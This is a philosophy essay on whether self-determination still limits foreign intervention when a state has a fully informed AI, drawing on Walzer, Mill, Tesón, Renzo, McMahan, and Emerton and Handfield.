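The chemical would kill nobody and would certainly work. Walzer assumes that his readers think Swedish social democracy far better than the Algerian regime. He is still certain that Sweden should not use the chemical, because the Algerians' religion and politics are "values for the Algerian people" and foreigners' preferences cannot override them. He admits it sounds paradoxical that a people has a right to a state that violates its rights, but he thinks this is the only kind of state these Algerians are likely to call their own.

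Walzer's critics might object that the Algerians never chose their regime. Walzer replies that no people has ever chosen its institutions at a single moment from the full range of alternatives. An authoritarian regime may reflect a view of the world that most of its subjects share, and such a view can be mistaken without being insane. Protecting only communities that arrive at an approved constitution would be like protecting only individuals who arrive at approved opinions.

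This case supports reading Walzer's presumption as a form of respect, since a rule meant for ignorant foreigners would no longer apply. Mill's worry that people lose a freedom they have not fought for does not arise either, because the chemical would give Algerians the ability to keep theirs.

But the chemical is disturbing mainly because it erases people's beliefs, and it would be just as disturbing if Algeria's own health ministry put it in the water. Suppose instead that Sweden's AI identifies six generals who would retire for a modest bribe, and correctly predicts that Algerians would then hold a free election and build a stable democracy. Sweden pays the generals, and nobody outside the plot learns of its part in it. This is still intervention by manipulation, as McMahan defines it, but many people will mind it much less than the chemical. Those who still object may feel that Algerians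 should have decided when to end the regime, and that Algerians now falsely believe they did.

In *Understanding the Political Defensive Privilege*, Emerton and Handfield (2014) discuss a case in which one liberal state takes over another and sets up institutions that protect people's rights equally well. To give the invader a motive, suppose that Sweden took over Norway without bloodshed, gave Norwegians the vote in Swedish elections and ran their hospitals slightly better. If a state matters only for how well it protects individual rights, Norwegians would have no reason to fight for their own. Emerton and Handfield find this highly counterintuitive. Most Norwegians would probably agree, and an AI's proof that the hospitals would improve would not change their minds.

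### The women the regime represses

The Algerian people, whose values Walzer defends, include the women the regime subordinates. If a woman runs away from a husband who beats her and the police bring her back, she will find little comfort in the fact that they are following an Algerian tradition. Her husband may value the tradition partly because it gives him this power.

Tesón argues that nobody else can refuse help on a victim's behalf. If someone is being held in a torture chamber, other members of the community cannot cite their interest in it to keep rescuers out, even if they had no part in the torture. He applied this to Afghanistan after the American and British invasion of 2001, writing that even an innocent male believer had no standing to object to efforts to liberate women.

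Walzer says his case would be no different if Algeria had a feminist movement, because foreigners "cannot judge the relative strength of such movements". This part of his answer depends on ignorance, which the AI could remove. It might report that 35 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men support the movement, and that another 30 per cent of women would do so if they were less afraid.

He also says that foreigners may not treat such a movement as the whole people until it has won enough support to change Algerian politics on its own. It will have to compromise along the way, and its aims will have changed by the time it wins. This is a poor reason to leave the runaway wife with her husband, since a prisoner does not need majority support before someone may free her, but it is a better reason not to impose the movement's current programme on everyone, including the women who disagree with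 it.

The women's case therefore doesn't justify everything the chemical would do. The chemical would also change the women, including feminists who want both equality and their faith. Tesón himself allows foreigners to use force only against extreme tyranny or anarchy, and only if the victims welcome it. He supports pressure without force against lesser injustices. The AI would make his conditions easier to apply, because it would know which women want help and whether they want a visa, a lawyer or a change in the law. Sweden could give visas to the women who want them without overriding anyone who has a right to refuse.

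### What certainty does to the calculation

A formula can show how ignorance and the value of self-determination combine. Let p be the chance that the outsider has judged correctly. Let B be the benefit of intervening if he is right, H the harm if he is wrong, and W the wrong of overriding the people, which he commits either way. The expected result of intervening is pB − (1 − p)H − W. This is positive only if

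p > (H + W)/(B + H).

Suppose that B is 100 and H is 300.

| Wrong of overriding the people (W) | Chance of being right that the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 0.75 |
| 50 | More than 0.875 |
| 100 or more | Out of reach |

If W is 0, the threshold is three in four, as before, and only ignorance prevents the outsider from acting. If W is 50, he needs to be surer, but he can still learn enough to act. If W is 100, he is not permitted to act even if he is certain.

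If a government has a fully informed AI, p is 1 and the harm of a mistake no longer matters, because there will be no mistakes. The condition becomes B > W, which means the benefit must exceed the wrong of overriding the people. The AI's facts do not settle how large that wrong is, so two governments with identical AIs could still disagree about whether to intervene.

The formula's results also roughly match Walzer's distinction between massacre and ordinary oppression. If intervening would stop a massacre, B might be 1,000. With W still at 100, the outsider needs only a 31 per cent chance of being right.

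Some critics think W is never large enough to matter. In *Revolution and Intervention*, Massimo Renzo writes that philosophers have largely abandoned the view that self-determination rules out intervention against ordinary oppression, and he tries to revive a version of it. Most people, he says, think that Canada may not invade the United States to stop health and criminal justice policies that violate the basic rights of vulnerable Americans, even if some of those Americans would welcome it. The example is weaker than it looks, because a war between Canada and the United States would be a catastrophe whatever one thinks about self-determination. A better test would be a case where Canada could change the policies by secretly bribing a few senators. Many Americans who hate the policies would probably still object.

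Other critics deny that anyone can subtract W from a benefit. In a footnote, Walzer adopts the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that rights are limits on what people may do, rather than goals for them to maximise. I may not read my neighbour's diary even if this would stop two other people from reading their neighbours' diaries. On this view, the Swedes would have no right to use the chemical merely because B was 101 and W was 100.

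Renzo thinks that self-determination always counts against intervening but that stronger reasons can outweigh it, and that for this kind of balancing "no simple formula can be offered". Even when it is outweighed, the intervener must first accept greater burdens to avoid overriding the people, perhaps by making concessions to their oppressors, and may owe them an apology or compensation afterwards. If B is 100 and W is 50, the formula gives a fully informed intervener a surplus of 50, but it leaves out what he must do before intervening and what he may owe afterwards.

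### Is predicted consent a kind of consent?

If the people agreed to an intervention, it would not override them and W would presumably be zero. Suppose the AI tells Sweden that nine in ten Algerians would accept the bribery plan if someone explained it to them privately. Sweden might claim that it already has their consent.

Doctors face a similar question with patients who are unconscious or too ill to decide. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a computer program could help predict which treatment such a patient would want, since relatives often guess wrong. Later proposals would train an AI on the patient's own messages and records. Critics object that even a correct prediction does not respect the patient as following his own decision would. Supporters can answer that he cannot decide, and that an accurate prediction at least serves his values rather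 than the doctor's.

A surgeon has to ask an awake patient for consent even if she knows he would agree to the operation. If she operates while he is asleep to save time, he can complain that she took away his chance to refuse, even though he would have said yes.

A prediction is therefore a better substitute for consent when there is no way to ask. People whose dictator prevents them from answering are in some ways like the unconscious patient, and an accurate prediction might be the best guide outsiders can get. But a government that can reach Algeria's whole water supply can probably find a way to ask Algerians for their consent.

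A whole people raises a further difficulty. Renzo argues that a community governs itself when what it does expresses the way its members have acted together, for example by voting or debating. A list of predicted answers involves no such activity. The AI could simulate the debate too, but the Algerians would not have taken part in it. If the AI could predict the next Norwegian election exactly, Norway could cancel the vote, seat the predicted winners and get the same parliament. But nobody would have voted for its members, and Norwegians would have lost the chance to vote differently from the prediction.

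Some philosophers would not see this as a loss in the case of intervention. Renzo reports that McMahan, in work from 2010, gave consent no independent role. On this view, a people's refusal may show that an intervention is too risky or that they would resist it, but the risk or the resistance is what makes it wrong. If this is correct, an outsider with the AI doesn't need to ask anyone, since he already knows the risks and the likely resistance. Anyone who thinks Sweden should still ask must believe that consent matters beyond being evidence of risk or resistance.

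People's approval afterwards is an even worse substitute. Everyone who drank the chemical would be glad of it, but only because the chemical made them glad. Bribing the generals would distort opinion less directly, but Algerians who grew up in the new democracy would judge the bribery by standards that the bribery itself had helped to give them.

### The facts behind a right to decide

Information could affect even a value-based ground for staying out. An argument from a people's right to decide depends on some assumptions about the people, and the AI could discover that those assumptions are false in a particular country.

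The objection from self-determination depends on there being one people. To use McMahan's examples, nobody thinks that all left-handed people should govern themselves as a group, or that the citizens of Sweden and Japan should do so together. He argues that self-determination is important only for groups with the right kind of unity, which may come from a shared language and customs or from shared political ideals. The members must also want to live together. Americans and Australians are both committed to democracy, but this does not mean that they should form one country.

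McMahan also imagines two communities, the Alphas and the Betas, who live intermingled in a country called Gamma and are fighting for control of all of it. The Alphas want to absorb the Betas or make them second-class citizens. The Betas would respect the Alphas' culture and even promote it. A foreigner who stays out to respect the self-determination of the people of Gamma is respecting a group with very little unity. Helping the Betas might leave both communities with more control over their own lives.

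A foreigner would struggle to recognize such a case, because each side would call the other intolerant. The AI would know, and it might also discover that two groups outsiders see as separate peoples think of themselves as one people with a bitter quarrel. But it could not discover how much unity a group needs before outsiders must respect its decisions, because that depends on why self-determination is valuable.

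The argument also assumes that the people can make decisions together. According to Renzo, they must be able to interact politically, have an adequate range of options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. If a government has destroyed these conditions, an intervention that restores them does not interrupt any collective decision. He compares such an intervention to a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets, which restricts their choices now but protects their ability to choose later. The AI could find out whether Algerians still argue about politics at home and in the mosque, or are too frightened to.

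This exception might be very large. Renzo writes that oppressive regimes typically undermine the conditions for self-determination. If so, ordinary oppression will often remove the objection to intervention that he set out to defend. He partly avoids this result by holding that a people can keep its right to self-determination while unable to exercise it, so outsiders should still respect the goals it chose earlier.

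Another assumption is that people value their political independence. Walzer points to the enormous importance colonial peoples attached to theirs after they won it. This is good evidence about former colonies, but the AI might find a small country where most people would happily join a richer neighbour and care only about keeping their language. Overriding them would then be a much smaller wrong than in Norway, though it might still be a wrong, since they could want to make the decision themselves.

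Mill's claim that people learn to be free citizens by fighting for their freedom is also partly about facts. *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* describes it as the view that political development is likely to succeed only without foreign interference. Even if that is generally true, it may be false of a particular people. The AI might find one that has run its own trade unions and village councils for decades and lacks only weapons. Tesón asks why freedom should be less valuable because someone else helped us to get it, but Mill worried only that we would seldom keep it.

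The AI could also confirm Mill's claim. If it found that a people would lose its freedom within ten years unless it won that freedom alone, Sweden would have a much stronger reason to stay out than Mill had, because he relied on a generalisation. The AI could confirm the other assumptions too, so a foreigner who now only suspects that a people is united and attached to its institutions would know it.

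### Ways of life that nobody can rank

Emerton and Handfield would investigate the fit between a people and its government in each case, whereas Walzer presumes it. They defend existing states partly by arguing that a government from outside will seldom be as stable as one that has grown up with its people. The AI might show that in some country an outside government would be as stable. But they also make an argument that may not depend on outsiders' ignorance.

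They agree that health, nutrition and long life are good for people everywhere. But they doubt that any single way of ranking such goods, or of trading one against another, is correct whatever institutions people live under. Their example is a restriction on choosing one's occupation, which can ruin a person's life in an industrial economy, where people live by selling their labour. The same restriction may do much less harm where nearly everyone farms or hunts for their own food. An outsider who scored both societies on the same list of liberties would misjudge the second.

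So far, this is only a reason for outsiders to learn more. Emerton and Handfield even accept that one function could measure the welfare of every individual in every society. Its inputs would have to include combinations of facts, such as living in a farming economy and being unable to choose one's occupation. An AI that knew this function could work out which of two people was better off.

In a stronger version of the argument, two whole ways of life may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Consider a woman who could fish in her home village or work as a nurse in the city, and who thinks neither life better than the other. If she thought them exactly equal, an extra £10 a month for nurses should decide the matter, but it probably wouldn't. She does not lack information, since she could have tried both lives and still feel the same.

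Two political orders might be related in the same way. A change from one to the other would alter what people want as well as how much of it they get, and they would judge the result by their new standards. An AI could then know everything about both orders and still be unable to say which was better. In the formula, B would have no value. Sweden would have no benefit to set against the disruption of changing the country and the wrong of overriding its people, so it should leave the existing order alone.

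This would not protect a government that starves its people, because people need food whatever their institutions. Emerton and Handfield also say that they do not excuse abhorrent treatment of individuals, even if most people in a culture endorse it. The Algerian women are a harder case. If institutions shape people's interests, a woman who grew up under the regime may have interests that it satisfies quite well. Luban compares such a fit to that between a boot and a face, which suggests that the regime deserves no credit for it. The AI could at least tell Sweden which women would still prefer their present lives if they knew all about the alternatives and had nothing to fear, and that preference would count for more than their silence does now.

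### Are these objections only distrust in disguise?

A sceptic could say that people need rules against intervention only because outsiders make mistakes and cannot be trusted, so an outsider who is certainly right and honest has no reason to hold back. The sceptic can also explain why the chemical still seems wrong to most people. In real life, those who want to change others for their own good are often mistaken or lying, and we cannot turn off our distrust because a philosopher tells us it is unnecessary this time, just as many people would refuse to eat soup from a new and perfectly clean bedpan.

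A defender of self-determination can look for cases where distrust matters less. Suppose your sister knows how you will vote, so she fills in your postal ballot and posts it. You trust her, she was right, and your candidate gets the same number of votes. You could still reasonably be angry. The sceptic will say that this anger is a useful habit too, because other people who did this would be less reliable than your sister. He can explain away any example like this, so examples alone will not refute him. But he could explain away his own moral feelings just as easily, including the feeling that outsiders should help people when they can.

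Even if the sceptic is right, the rule would protect people from more than outsiders' ignorance. The AI gives Sweden accurate information, but other governments cannot see that Sweden has such an AI. If ten governments claim to have one and only two do, all ten will use an exception for fully informed interveners. Emerton and Handfield acknowledge this sort of reason for leaving decisions to local people: every state would be tempted to claim a right to intervene, and misuse would be very harmful and hard to police. The people themselves could not check much of what the AI said about them.

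Sweden may also be partial. Suppose the AI finds two ways to replace the Algerian regime. The first is worth 100 to Algerians and 10 to Sweden, through extra trade. The second is worth 40 to Algerians and 80 to Sweden, because the new government would sell it cheap gas. If W is 50, only the first plan is justified. A selfish Swedish government would choose the second, which it might never have found without the AI, and the AI would help it avoid the blunders that might have warned Algerians.

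Even well-meaning outsiders may care less about a country's future than its own people do. Tesón, who supports humanitarian intervention, points out that foreign victors have less incentive than local ones to look after a country, because it is not theirs in the long run. An AI could tell Swedish voters everything about a water shortage in southern Algeria, and they might still prefer to spend public money on Swedish schools.

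The harm caused by force would also remain, although the AI would help to reduce it. The AI could find the plan that killed the fewest people, but if that plan still killed 4,000, Sweden would know their names in advance and could no longer say that it had hoped for fewer deaths.

Walzer gives a reason for caution that applies when outsiders intervene in many countries. He fears that global politics would often be as brutal as politics within states, and more dangerous, because it would leave people with no refuge and no examples of political alternatives. Using the Swedish chemical on one country would still leave many other kinds of state in the world, but if Sweden used it everywhere, people could no longer see how other societies did things, even if each country gained. The AI could not easily put a value on this loss, because it would know everything about existing peoples but not what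 they might have invented.

### Telling people what the AI knows

Sweden could share the AI's knowledge with Algerians instead of acting on it. Walzer thinks foreigners may join a people's arguments about its government, and he writes that philosophers who want to set the world right should do it "by making arguments, not by summoning up armies".

Let q be the chance that a people will secure the benefit B for itself once it has the information. If informing people wrongs nobody and changes nothing when it fails, it is worth qB, while a fully informed intervention is worth B − W. Informing them is therefore better if q is greater than 1 − W/B. If B is 100 and W is 50, q must be greater than 0.5. If the government is carrying out a massacre, and B is 1,000 and W is 100, q must be greater than 0.9. Villagers with no weapons and nowhere to run will rarely have such a good chance of stopping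 the massacre.

Some of the AI's information would be easy to share, such as the death toll in a prison or the cost of the ruler's palaces. Facts about what people privately think are more awkward. Suppose the AI knows that 70 per cent of Algerians reject the regime but only 5 per cent are willing to risk prison by protesting. If Sweden publishes only the first figure, people might protest because they expect others to join them, but if it publishes both, they might stay at home. A government that knows exactly what each announcement will do can therefore choose the result by withholding true information.

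Sweden could avoid this kind of manipulation by letting Algerians put their own questions to the AI and giving everyone the same answers. The secret police would ask questions too, so the AI would have to withhold anything that identified individuals. The AI could still foresee that some honest answers would set off protests. But foresight alone would not make the answers an intervention in McMahan's sense, because a government can foresee a change without intending it. For example, a newspaper editor may know that a story will force a minister to resign, but print it because her readers have asked what happened to their money.
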